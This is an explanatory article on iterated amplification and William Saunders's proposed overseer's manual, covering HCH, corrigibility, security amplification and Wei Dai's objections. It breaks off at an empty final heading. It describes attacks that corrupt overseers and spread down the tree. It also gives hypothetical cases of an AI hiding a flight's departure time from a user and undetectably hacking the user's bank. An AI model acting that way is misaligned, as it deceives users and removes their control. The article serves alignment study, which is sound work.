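# The Overseer's Manual: Written Instructions for Human Overseers in Iterated Amplification

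## Iterated amplification and the overseer who sees only small inputs

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training an AI system on tasks that no single person could carry out or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, developed it between 2016 and 2018. A human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines their replies into an answer. The assistant then learns to produce such answers directly, and the overseer repeats the process with the improved assistant. The method's safety depends on the overseer's judgement, repeated a very large number of times, so what the overseer is allowed to read matters a good deal. William Saunders later suggested that overseers should follow a manual that safety researchers had written and tested in advance.

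Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, meaning labels or scores. People can label images, but they can't reliably score an economic policy or the defence of a large computer network, and the real results take years to arrive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says that developers often use a proxy in such cases, such as users' reported satisfaction, and that a system that strongly optimises the proxy may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification is meant to build a training signal for these tasks from judgements that people can make.

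### One question and its tree

Suppose someone asks whether the Smoot–Hawley tariff, an American law that raised duties on imports, caused the Great Depression. An overseer might split the question like this:

- Was the Smoot–Hawley tariff a cause of the Great Depression?
  - When did the tariff become law?
  - When did the Depression begin?
  - Did the tariff make the Depression worse?
    - How far did American exports fall after the tariff?
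    - How much of that fall came from foreign retaliation?
    - How large a part of the economy were exports?

The slump began in the summer of 1929 and the tariff came in June 1930, so the tariff did not start the slump. Whether it made the slump worse is harder to answer, so that question is split further.

In the amplification step, the overseer (H) works on a question with several copies of the current assistant (X). H asks a subquestion, reads the subanswer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer. In the distillation step, X learns to predict that answer from the question alone. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only what a person could answer unaided, such as the date of a well-known law. Once X learns these simple answers, H can use them to judge whether the tariff made the Depression worse. X then learns to judge that too, which helps H answer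 the top question. Each amplification step splits a question only once, and the deeper tree builds up over training. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. OpenAI said it hoped to end up with a fully automated system that can solve large composite tasks, despite starting with no direct training signal for them.

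The 2018 experiments covered five toy tasks, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 links. A hand-coded algorithm played the human. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. The results show that the loop can be stable, but as Christiano and colleagues point out, they don't show whether people can split up messy real questions. In their design, the overseer also sees only small parts of a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document, because one person may not be able to take in the whole. Christiano also wants to keep the view small for security reasons.

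Christiano describes the goal of the training with an imaginary arrangement called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. A trained model could only approximate this. Commenters asked how the recursion ever ends. It ends if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only questions smaller than his own, but not if he passes every question on unchanged. One commenter suggested there could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that if the questions do not shrink, more than one solution fits the definition of HCH, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one.

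He guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and asks ten subquestions, could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could refer to material without copying it out. A full tree of this kind contains more than a billion days of human work. He added that most people were less optimistic.

### Corrigibility

Christiano wants every round of training to preserve corrigibility. His *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word in the broadest possible sense. A corrigible AI helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. People often use the word more narrowly, for example to mean an AI's readiness to let people switch it off. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) shortens Christiano's definition to being helpful to the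 user and keeping the user in control, though Dai notes that his own use of the word differs somewhat from Christiano's.

Simply trying to preserve the user's values may not work, because long chains of delegation distort them. An instruction that passes through a hundred well-meaning assistants may become something its author would not recognise. Christiano replies that an assistant with a slightly wrong picture of the user's preferences can still know that the user would want the picture improved. Small errors would then tend to shrink, and he describes a broad "basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. This argument is informal. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, reports that he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be unsafe to learn, or not robust.

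Two gaps in it matter for the overseer. The first is that a group of corrigible people can behave incorrigibly. An overseer deciding what to do might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Together, these innocent-looking questions lead to an action that is optimal for an approximate model of the user, with no allowance for the user's wish to correct the model. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Christiano preferred to ask what one should do given a best guess about the user's values, and admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer must do to be corrigible. He concluded that good sense would not be enough, and that the human has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem.

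The other gap is that an overseer can be corrigible on nearly every input but fail badly on a few. Christiano acknowledges in *Corrigibility* that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures.

### How corruption spreads

Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively, even if nobody designed it to. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) gives as examples a misleading philosophical argument, some form of blackmail, and a human counterpart of the adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause an image classifier to make a mistake.

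Suppose the overseer looking into foreign retaliation in the tariff tree reads a false but very persuasive argument that decent people ought to sabotage the project, and accepts it. The overseer's next reply may repeat the argument to whoever asked the question, and the overseer's own subquestions may carry it further down the tree. Distillation makes this worse because a model that learns to imitate people inherits their weak points. Any training process that searches hard for outputs people will approve of also makes it worse, because the search is likely to find outputs that people have no good reason to approve of.

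Scale adds to the danger. If each overseer independently has a probability p of meeting a corrupting input, then the probability that at least one of n overseers meets one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the probability that at least one overseer is corrupted is about 0.1% with a thousand overseers, 63% with a million, and 99.995% with ten million. A tree in which everyone asks ten subquestions passes ten million members at the seventh level below the top. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. They also assume that the overseers fail independently, which is doubtful because they are all copies of one person. If all ten million always met the same input, the chance of any corruption would be only one in a million, but every overseer would then be corrupted at once. The expected number of corrupted overseers among the ten million is ten whether they fail independently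 or together, before any of them has passed anything on.

Redundancy helps with lapses that originate in the overseer rather than the input. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him lapse independently at that rate and the majority answer is used, the failure rate falls to about three in a trillion. He calls this approach reliability amplification. It is useless against an attack, because every copy reads the same argument and is persuaded by it.

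### Security amplification

Christiano's proposed remedy is security amplification, which combines many overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Suppose that queries have some measurable complexity, that the simplest query that corrupts a lone overseer has complexity k_A, and that a group can split any query into simpler ones until it reaches foundational queries, of complexity k₀, which it cannot split further. If k₀ is below k_A, the group can break a dangerous query into pieces that are each too simple to do harm, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Building a group out of such groups raises the complexity an attack needs again, and Christiano hopes that repeating this will leave no feasible attack.

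All this needs a definition of complexity, and he offers one based on rarity. Imagine a person who produces queries at random by some procedure that is not actively malicious. Let μ(Q) be the probability that query Q comes out. Its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), which gives bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Half of the time the procedure picks a random query and then takes one of the N subqueries that arise in answering it. For any subquery Q′ it follows that

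μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over all the queries Qᵢ that give rise to Q′. The subquery "When did [a] happen?" comes up in asking whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and in a great many other inquiries, all of which add to its probability. Splitting Q′ off from Q lowers the complexity as long as Q supplies less than 1/2N of the total probability of those parent queries. With 16 subqueries per query the threshold is 1/32, so a subquery must discard about five bits of information about where it came from.

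Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition and expects a better one. The definition also leaves open whether rare queries are the dangerous ones. A threat against someone's family, for example, is a short, ordinary sentence. Simple queries therefore need a separate check, and he thinks brute force could be very effective here. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. If they deliberately look for trouble, they should find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random queries seems feasible. Christiano would be surprised if such a search broke a careful, well-briefed overseer, and if it did, he would expect to be able to strengthen the overseer. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack, and fairly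 unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He does not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

### High and low bandwidth

Saunders saw that readers of Christiano had two different kinds of overseer in mind, and named them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and may read as much of the input as fits in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a finite set, both in the original question and in the results of subqueries, and passes on everything else unread. In Saunders's reading, Christiano's plan depends on the low-bandwidth kind, because a high-bandwidth overseer would probably become corrupted after enough rounds of amplification. Christiano did think other methods might make a high-bandwidth version secure, such as training the distilled model to behave well in the worst case.

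Saunders took Christiano's two guesses as sizes for the set of permitted inputs. Choosing one item from 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and choosing one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. He converted them into more familiar quantities:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ inputs, probably safe | 10³⁰ inputs, probably unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
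| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The word count in the bottom row seems too high because it assumes only about 2.6 bits a word, which is low for English. The range of two to seven arbitrary words is a safer guide. Either way, the overseer sees at most about a sentence. This restriction makes the overseer less capable, since people often rely on knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see the whole task.

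### Meta-execution

How could anyone work on a hundred-page document through an opening of that size? Christiano's method is meta-execution. Its basic object is a message, which consists of some text together with pointers. A pointer is a label such as [1] that stands for another message, or for an agent, whose contents the overseer has not opened. The tariff question might go as follows:

1. An overseer receives the message "Was [1] a cause of [2]?" and sees nothing else. Behind [1] is a description of the tariff, and behind [2] one of the Depression. Either could be a sentence or a library.
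2. The overseer starts a new agent and sends it "When did [1] begin?" The new agent gets the pointer and can open a part of what lies behind it, or hand that work to others.
3. The reply is "On date [3]." The overseer has no need to read the date. A similar exchange about [2] brings back [4].
4. The overseer asks another agent "Is [3] later than [4]?" and reads the reply, "Yes."
5. The overseer writes "[1] did not start [2]" and sends it to whoever asked. The overseer's part is over.

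Each time the overseer looks at something or sends a message, they use one unit of a computing budget, which they must share with any agent that is expected to reply. When the budget runs out, the overseer must answer immediately, even if the answer is only a request for more. Messages and existing agent states never change. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that sending a message to an agent returns a pointer to its new state, while the old state stays available for other questions.

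The overseer in step 1 would have read the same words if [1] had stood for a bank failure and [2] for a war. One permitted input therefore covers an unlimited range of subjects, so a finite set of inputs can cover many more cases than it has inputs.

Some agent eventually has to open the pointers, but it opens only a very small piece. Christiano considers an overseer who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no agent would need to read the phrase. One agent sees that there is a sentence with a list of words [x], others each see a single word, and others handle an assertion that something has a certain property. An attacker would have to get the overseers to assemble the phrase themselves, which they make difficult by randomly varying their wording.

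Persuasive arguments are harder to break into small pieces, because somebody must eventually judge whether the argument holds. The overseers could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and then examine the steps by which they reached a verdict. Christiano saw that an argument might still pass if it looked convincing at every level of review. He struggled to construct a plausible example, and was unsure whether to still call such an argument unreasonable. In 2016 he wrote that the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all. He later added a note that the basic approach to security amplification still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution on its own clearly could not work.

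### The human as a lookup table

When the set of permitted inputs is finite, a lookup table could replace the human overseer. Someone would build it by showing a person every input and recording each response. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries a year, 10⁸ inputs would take one person 500 years, or 500 people one year. Doing this for 10³⁰ inputs would be impossible in practice.

The equivalence holds only if the overseer starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, which meta-execution arranges by starting new agents. The input limit must also cover everything the overseer sees during a task. An overseer who reads a question and four replies of 27 bits each has seen 135 bits, and a table of all possible combinations would have far more than 10³⁰ rows.

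Saunders infers from this that anyone who doubts that a great many copies of a lookup table could perform some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth human overseers could perform it. Christiano accepts the comparison. He argues that if the restricted overseer is capable enough, a giant table of human responses to simple questions forms a "core" for reasoning, and using it enough times could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He estimated that, if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans. With an explicit core, researchers have to work out beforehand how to split questions both competently and corrigibly, and Saunders's manual would put that work into writing.

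## Saunders's case for a manual written in advance

William Saunders suggested an "overseer's manual" in April 2018, in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Dai doubted that people who see only small pieces of a task could still work out how to help the user and keep the user in control. Saunders replied that they could prepare beforehand, for example with a manual containing a checklist for behaving corrigibly. Saunders has worked at Google, at Ought (which ran experiments on splitting up tasks) and later on OpenAI's alignment team. His post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, also from April 2018, grew partly out of this exchange and compares a restricted overseer to a lookup table, but it doesn't mention a manual. He developed the idea in full in February 2019, in a post about different ways of picturing HCH.

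### Preparation before the work starts

A low-bandwidth overseer can use only a few bits of input to choose subquestions and write a reply, and has little time to think. Saunders pointed out that neither limit applies to preparation done before the overseer starts work, which he called "precomputation." He suggested that researchers could spend a long time training overseers in AI safety, write the manual, and think hard about how people might misinterpret a task once it is broken into small pieces. They could also red-team the overseers by looking for queries that lead them into mistakes.

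Someone with 15 minutes may well miss an ambiguity in a query. Saunders asked whether a community of AI researchers, given a long time to think, could train that person to find it with the help of assistants. He agreed that this seemed hard and could fail, and wanted to try it in experiments such as Ought's.

Saunders illustrates the value of training with the universal prior, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Christiano had argued that some of those programs could contain agents that manipulate the predictions. An untrained assistant might think it a good idea to use this method in a search, but one who has read Christiano's argument knows to avoid it, even if they can see only a small part of the current task.

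Saunders thought the preparation should be safe because people would do it in normal circumstances. A research team that reads whole documents and takes months to decide is much less exposed than a tree of ten million overseers, and no training process is searching for text that will persuade it. But this is only a reason to expect the researchers to stay well-meaning. They could still write a bad instruction, which every overseer would then follow.

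Saunders distinguishes two senses of corrigibility, and the preparation is meant to guarantee only the first. "Intent corrigibility" means that the system never deliberately works towards a bad outcome, and "consequence corrigibility" means that its actions actually leave the user in control. Suppose a user is happy for an AI to hack a bank as long as the user doesn't go to jail. If the AI underestimates the police and the user is arrested, the AI has failed only in the second sense. Saunders thinks iterated amplification needs a worst-case guarantee about intent but can aim only for good average performance on consequences, because no reasoner with finite resources could guarantee more. He thinks a guarantee about intent may be possible because it has to cover only a finite set of queries, which researchers can study at length.

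Overseers who see very little may be too incompetent to leave the user in control, but letting them see more may lose the guarantee about intent that the restriction can preserve. Saunders did not know whether any amount in between would be good enough. He thought it somewhat likely that an agent would understand corrigibility before it became competent enough to cause harm on purpose. Some narrow skills could be dangerous without any such understanding, so the overseer would have to avoid training those first.

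### Bob, Alice and three versions of HCH

In the 2019 post, Bob is a hired worker and Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers. Saunders describes three versions of HCH, the first named after Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

| | Mechanical Turk | Lookup Table | Overseer's Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works out how to split questions | Bob, during the task | Alice's team, beforehand | Alice's team, beforehand |
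| What Bob does | Reads a question, thinks briefly, asks other workers and combines their answers | Nothing, because the table replaces him | Studies the manual and applies its rules while the team monitors his work |
| Why it might be safe | Bob means well, reasons as people do, and writes in language that others can check | The team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the system and demonstrations of it | The same, together with experiments on how people like Bob use the manual |

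Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk version leaves out something essential. It might be safer than a computation with no people in it, but he would find it hard to trust as the system grew, because it could hand control to an unsafe computational process, deliberately or by accident. Bob can mean well and still not realize that a search he is about to order is dangerous. Alice's team can work that out beforehand, though Saunders leaves open how much of this design work a safe system would need. He reads Christiano's plan as relying on overseers' good intentions only to ensure that nobody is trying to sabotage the system, and on careful thought in advance about how overseers should act for the rest of its safety.

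With a manual, Bob is in effect a compressed lookup table, and the team needs him only because the full table would be too large to write down. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German version of every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. The comparison doesn't quite suit his case, since translators rely on a great deal that no manual contains.

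### How many inputs a manual can cover

Alice's team writes 100 million entries in the Lookup Table version. Each entry lists the subquestions to ask and includes some simple computer code to combine the answers. At one minute per entry and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take about 830 person-years. A minute is very little time for such an entry, but even at an hour each, the table would take 50,000 person-years, which is still conceivable for a very large project.

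There are far too many possible ten-word inputs for any project to cover. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ten-word strings, most of them gibberish. If each word of ordinary English carries about six bits of information, roughly 10¹⁸ of these strings are typical sentences, which is in the uncertain range between Christiano's 10⁸ and 10³⁰. But an attacker doesn't have to write a typical sentence.

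A manual could still tell Bob how to handle all of these inputs, but it would no longer keep the full low-bandwidth guarantee. The set of inputs is finite, so in principle a lookup table could replace Bob. In practice nobody could fill in the table or check it, so the team would have to test Bob on a sample and infer how he behaves on the rest. If Bob safely handles 100 million queries drawn at random from those the system will meet, testers can be 95% confident that his failure rate is below about three in 100 million. At that rate, a system that asks a billion queries could still fail about 30 times, and Saunders feared that even one corrupted overseer could try to spread the attack to others.

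The guarantee still holds if Bob sees only the 100 million permitted inputs and the manual only saves the team from writing out every response. The manual could also fix the form of what he sees. In the discussion with Dai, Saunders gave the example of a query about one word w in a sentence whose other parts stay hidden behind pointers. Bob would send out a further query for each meaning that w might have. One short instruction then covers every word in the vocabulary, about 10,000 inputs, and an attacker can show Bob only one word. Letting Bob choose ten words to read would be less safe, because a threat or the start of an argument fits easily into ten words.

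### What an entry has to say

One entry would have to rule out the incorrigible split described earlier. In Saunders's wording, the overseer asks "What are the user's values?" and then "What action is best according to these values?" Suppose the user wants a cheap flight, and V, the answer to the first subquestion, includes the price but omits the user's dislike of overnight flights. The best action according to V is to book the cheapest flight, which leaves at two in the morning. If the overseers answering the second subquestion can predict that the user would cancel on seeing the departure time, the best plan according to V is to hide the time until it is too late to cancel, even though nobody in the tree intended to deceive the user.

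Saunders wondered whether the trouble arises only when the second subquestion draws on a better model of the user than the first. The system could then know that V is wrong and that the user would want to correct it. Christiano thought the second subquestion could never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimisation. "What does the user want?" is a reasonable question for predicting which action the user would judge best, but it is a mistake to use the pair of questions to decide what to do.

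The question he preferred presents V only as a best guess and asks what to do in light of it. This gives the AI a reason to ask the user about V, which it would lack if it took V as correct, because the reply could not then change what V recommends. Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them. Christiano answered that the system must also represent the fact that V is supposed to be the *user's* values, because that determines which information is worth having.

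The same care has to reach very small tasks. Christiano's example was making toast. An overseer should not ask simply for the fastest way to make the user some toast, but for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, or for a fast method together with its pros and cons. Someone has to work out the pros and cons at the same time as the method. An entry built from his advice might read:

- Do not ask "What action is best according to [v]?"
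- Ask "Given that [v] is our best guess about the user's values, what should we do?"
- Ask for the drawbacks of a plan together with the plan.
- Reject any plan with a step that stops the user from interfering.

Changing the question isn't enough to make the system safe, because another overseer has to answer "what should we do?" and could do so by picking whatever scores highest on V. The manual therefore needs an entry for that question too, and for the questions that follow from it. Christiano thought overseers could probably preserve the wish to be corrigible through all these questions, though he wasn't sure. He expected the tree would have to be larger to reach the same performance.

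### When overseers understand words differently

One reader of the 2019 post compared HCH to a game of Chinese whispers. Each person understands words a little differently, so errors could accumulate as questions and answers pass from person to person. In the tariff example, one overseer may take "cause" to mean that the Depression would not have happened without the tariff, while another may take it to mean only that the tariff made things worse. The first will answer no and the second may answer yes, and whoever combines their replies won't see that they understood the word differently.

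Saunders agreed that someone needs to deal with this problem. A manual could define terms and give examples of how to interpret questions, while people writing a lookup table could agree on meanings among themselves. He had suggested elsewhere that an overseer could ask for a problem to be solved in several ways and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. That would expose the two readings of "cause", but it would not help if everyone misread the manual in the same way.

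The 2018 discussion suggests how easily that could happen. Both Dai and Saunders misunderstood Christiano's original paragraph about the user's values, although they knew his work well. Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had been confused too, and said that one more sentence, on what to do instead, could have prevented his own misreading. Alice's team could find such gaps by testing drafts on people like Bob, but they would have to do this before training, since Bob can't ask what a sentence means halfway through a task.

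### Problems to solve before training starts

Saunders thought that researchers would have to solve several hard problems before they could use low-bandwidth overseers. They would need to know how to split tasks into small pieces in a way that is corrigible and capable enough to be useful. A high-bandwidth overseer could make some of these decisions during the work, but a low-bandwidth one needs an explicit method.

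They would also need a clearer definition of corrigibility to tell whether a given split is corrigible. Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and undetectably hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Saunders thought it was a failure of intent, because the AI had over-optimised an approximate model of the user's morals without asking clarifying questions. On his view the manual must prevent such cases, and he thought it could do so with the general lesson that optimising an approximation can lead to unwanted results, whereas Christiano considered them outside the guarantee. Alice's team would have to settle this before deciding which test results count as safety failures.

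Philosophical questions are harder still. A competent person with a good summary of a decision can often choose sensibly without an explicit decision theory. Overseers who see only one sentence at a time can't do this, so researchers would have to understand how people make progress in philosophy well enough to break it into explicit steps. Saunders imagined an algorithm, far too large to run directly, that would produce the criteria for a good decision theory and a set of candidate theories to search. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano likewise expected a core for reasoning to automate the way people answer such questions rather than contain the answers. He told Dai that the system could also admit ignorance or pass the question to another process. Dai replied that it would still need enough philosophical competence to know when to do so.

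Christiano thought it conceivable that an existing person could avoid incorrigible optimisation by being paranoid, but realistically he expected it to go well only because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory. Saunders became more nervous about iterated amplification once he understood how much it depended on low-bandwidth overseers. He thought a simpler version, in which people read freely and without this preparation, might serve as a fallback if nothing better was ready in time. It would have to be limited to specific tasks and modest amplification, and be replaced as soon as possible.

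### Help from a high-bandwidth system

Unaided people may not be clever enough to write the instructions. A commenter on Saunders's 2018 post suggested first building a high-bandwidth system and having it either construct the core for reasoning or oversee the low-bandwidth system. The high-bandwidth system would handle fewer inputs and run for less time than one that did all the work, so it would have fewer chances to become corrupted. People might also be able to check its instructions even if they could not have written them.

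Another participant saw a danger in the checking, because a corrupted system could put the malicious input into the instructions and so corrupt the people who read them. The reply was that a high-bandwidth tree of 10²⁰ members might almost certainly fail, but one of 10¹⁵ might not, and might still be large enough to produce good instructions.

This works only if corruption is extremely rare. Suppose each member independently has a one in 10¹⁷ chance of being corrupted. The smaller tree then has about a 1% chance of containing any corrupted members, while the larger one would contain about a thousand. If the chance is instead one in ten billion, even the smaller tree would contain about 100,000 corrupted members. A test of 100 million random queries would still probably find nothing wrong, so tests of that size can't show whether the smaller tree is safe enough to write a manual.

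Bob also has to read the whole manual, which is long. Reading it may be an acceptable risk if Alice's team writes it in normal circumstances, but if an insecure AI system writes it, an attack could reach every overseer before the limit on inputs applies.

It may be safer to have AI systems test the instructions than write them. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, which is about instructions for AIs themselves, proposes using AIs that follow instructions to red-team those instructions in detail. It argues that most reasonable instructions would clearly forbid sabotage or attempts to take over the world, but that some cases may be philosophically more subtle. The split about the user's values is a subtle case, because neither question looks like sabotage. An AI tester could look for more such splits and report each as a short query. People could then examine the queries one at a time, without reading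 a whole manual from a system they don't trust.

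## Wei Dai's doubt about knowledge that people cannot put into words

A manual can contain only what its writers can put into words. Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people cannot articulate much of what makes them helpful.

Dai used translation as his example, and Christiano credits him with it. Someone who has seen many English phrases paired with their French translations learns to predict the French for a new one, but may be able to reach that knowledge only by translating something. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepted losing this knowledge and would split tasks anyway. No translator would look at a whole sentence, the quality of translation would fall, and after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond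 only to the billion most common queries.

Dai thought the damage would go well beyond translation. His argument runs as follows:

1. People translate, work out what a request means and stay helpful partly by using knowledge that they cannot state.
2. They can use this knowledge only on the kind of input they learned it from, such as a whole sentence in its context, or a whole request from a person whose situation they know.
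3. A low-bandwidth overseer never sees an input of that kind.
4. So the overseer cannot use the knowledge, either to carry out a task or to decide how to split it.
5. What remains is an overseer who takes words too literally and has no independent judgement of what the user wants.

Step 4 matters most, because splitting tasks is the overseer's whole job. Dai said that when he tries to be corrigible himself, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He could not explain how he does most of this. An overseer without these abilities might not notice they were missing, since people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't see that a sentence is ambiguous.

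Another participant in the discussion gave an example that is directly relevant to manuals. An awkward friend goes on a date with clever replies written on slips of paper, and reads from them when he can't think of an answer. Telling him to stop is easy, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with it in a way that would also keep him from making the next mistake of the same type. Christiano replied that such cases are good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but that they don't show that an AI needs to share it to be safe.

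Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. One person may be able to use a skill but not explain it, while a group gets the same result by another method. For example, a surveyor can measure a slope that a walker only feels. Much of the later argument was about whether such methods exist for the skills an overseer needs.

### Learning from people outside the tree

Christiano proposed making up for lost expertise by letting the system consult the outside world, including human experts. Dai reasoned that a sufficiently amplified system could study texts and recordings, question people, and infer what users tend to mean and what keeps users in control. It could then use the results to split tasks better. But if the overseers contribute only the ability to carry out steps literally, he could not see what they add to ordinary machine learning from the same material.

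He also saw a dilemma in having the system ask an experienced personal assistant how to handle a user's request. If the system shows the assistant the request and all the user's correspondence, an attack in the correspondence could corrupt the assistant, and the system would then learn from a corrupted teacher. If it shows the assistant one phrase at a time, the assistant has no advantage over the overseers.

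Christiano had already granted part of this. He wrote that using outside expertise means trading benefits against risks, so his proposal does not remove the problem, though it may isolate it from the problem of training the agent. When a commenter asked why the size of the pieces should be the deciding factor, he answered that there are many reasons one might consider an input safe, and that he had chosen to rely on the safety of simple queries. Someone could therefore escape the dilemma by finding a test of safety that large inputs can pass, but Christiano did not offer one there.

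### Whether competence can come later

Christiano's main reply was that the overseer need not understand people well at the start. He hoped to find a core for reasoning that, as it is amplified, does not work against the user and gets better at modelling the user and noticing ambiguities. He agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities, even after a few rounds of amplification.

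Dai then wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigible. He had thought it required a nearly human ability to model the user, because some items on Christiano's list, such as helping users to clarify their preferences, seem to need it. Christiano meant that the system should help with these things as well as it can. He called the post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

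The correction removes the charge that a low-bandwidth overseer must be incorrigible in Christiano's sense, but it leaves the charge of incompetence. The AI that hacks into the user's bank when asked to make money shows why incompetence is serious. Dai argued that an AI that models its user much less well than a typical person would must either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or frequently make mistakes like the bank hack. He didn't think most people would call either kind of system aligned.

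Christiano thought a competent system would easily avoid hacking a bank, and that such a mistake would be far too minor to push the system out of the basin of attraction around acceptable outcomes. He did not expect the system to be much more dangerous than a human assistant, because modelling the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also expected its skill at predicting people to depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how the model used it, and much less on the early rounds of amplification.

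Dai answered that the abilities might arrive unevenly. Amplification may need few rounds for one skill and many for another, and the trained model also has to be able to learn each skill, so a weakness in either would leave the system poor at that skill. A system could then become very good at making money while still being poor at guessing what its owner would object to. Nothing in the exchange rules this out. A manual could tell overseers to check with the user whenever they are unsure, but this helps only if they notice that they have reason to be unsure. A rule to check every time would avoid that problem, but the system would then ask about everything.

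### One sentence taken apart

Dai asked Christiano to show how overseers who see only small inputs could work out the meaning of a subtly ambiguous sentence. The sentence starts with "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends with "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched a decomposition that uses meta-execution, shown here with its pointers in square brackets:

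1. An overseer receives the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [X]?" and does not open [X].
2. The overseer goes through every way of cutting the list into a first part [a] and a second part [b]. A sentence of 20 words has 19 such cuts.
3. For each cut, the overseer asks other agents for the most plausible meanings of [a] and of [b], and how plausible each meaning is.
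4. The overseer pairs every meaning of [a] with every meaning of [b], and asks what each pair could mean when one phrase follows the other.
5. One of the cuts falls between "class" and "couldn't". For [a] an agent returns roughly "a noun phrase whose use implies [x] and that refers to [y]". For [b] it returns roughly "a verb phrase whose use implies [z], and which says that its subject satisfies [w]".
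6. The most plausible combination is a sentence whose use implies [x] and [z], and which says that whatever [y] refers to satisfies [w].
7. The overseer compares this with the other candidates. Further agents look at what each meaning would imply, how else a speaker could have expressed it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

Here [y] refers to some of the undisciplined children and [w] to being unable to sit still for long. This gives the straightforward reading that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still for long and others perhaps could.

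Dai's second reading was that the undisciplined children as a group tended to be unable to sit still, which a speaker who uses "some of" loosely could well mean. Christiano said that the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find this reading. He was not sure it could find it without searching a very large database for that idiomatic usage, or searching explicitly through nearby meanings that someone might have confused with the literal one. Even then the second reading would start at a disadvantage, although the context or general knowledge of what people say might count in its favor. So on this example the procedure probably gives the literal answer first, as Dai predicted, and finds the other only with much more work.

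There are about 1.8 billion ways to divide a 20-word sentence in two repeatedly until only single words remain, and Christiano noted that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow. But the sentence contains only 210 different unbroken phrases, so a system that stores and reuses its answers has far less work to do. A trained model that can directly answer questions lower in the tree reduces the work further.

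Dai had asked for the exact inputs, outputs and subquestions along one complete path from the top of the tree to the bottom, and later wrote that Christiano's reply was not as detailed or complete as he had hoped. He also pointed out that the decomposition replaces the skill of translating with the skill of analysing language, which may be harder for a model to learn. Machine learning systems could already translate in 2018, but as far as Dai knew they could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability.

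Wei Dai gave a similar example from physics. A model might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from examples, while overseers who split up the same problem would need to simulate quantum mechanics, which is much harder to learn. Christiano replied that the system would not have to simulate anything. It could use any pattern that predicted well, even one that nobody could explain, but it would then need a separate argument that doing so was safe. Overseers can learn from a manual when to trust such a pattern, but not why it works.

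### The image game and the two faces

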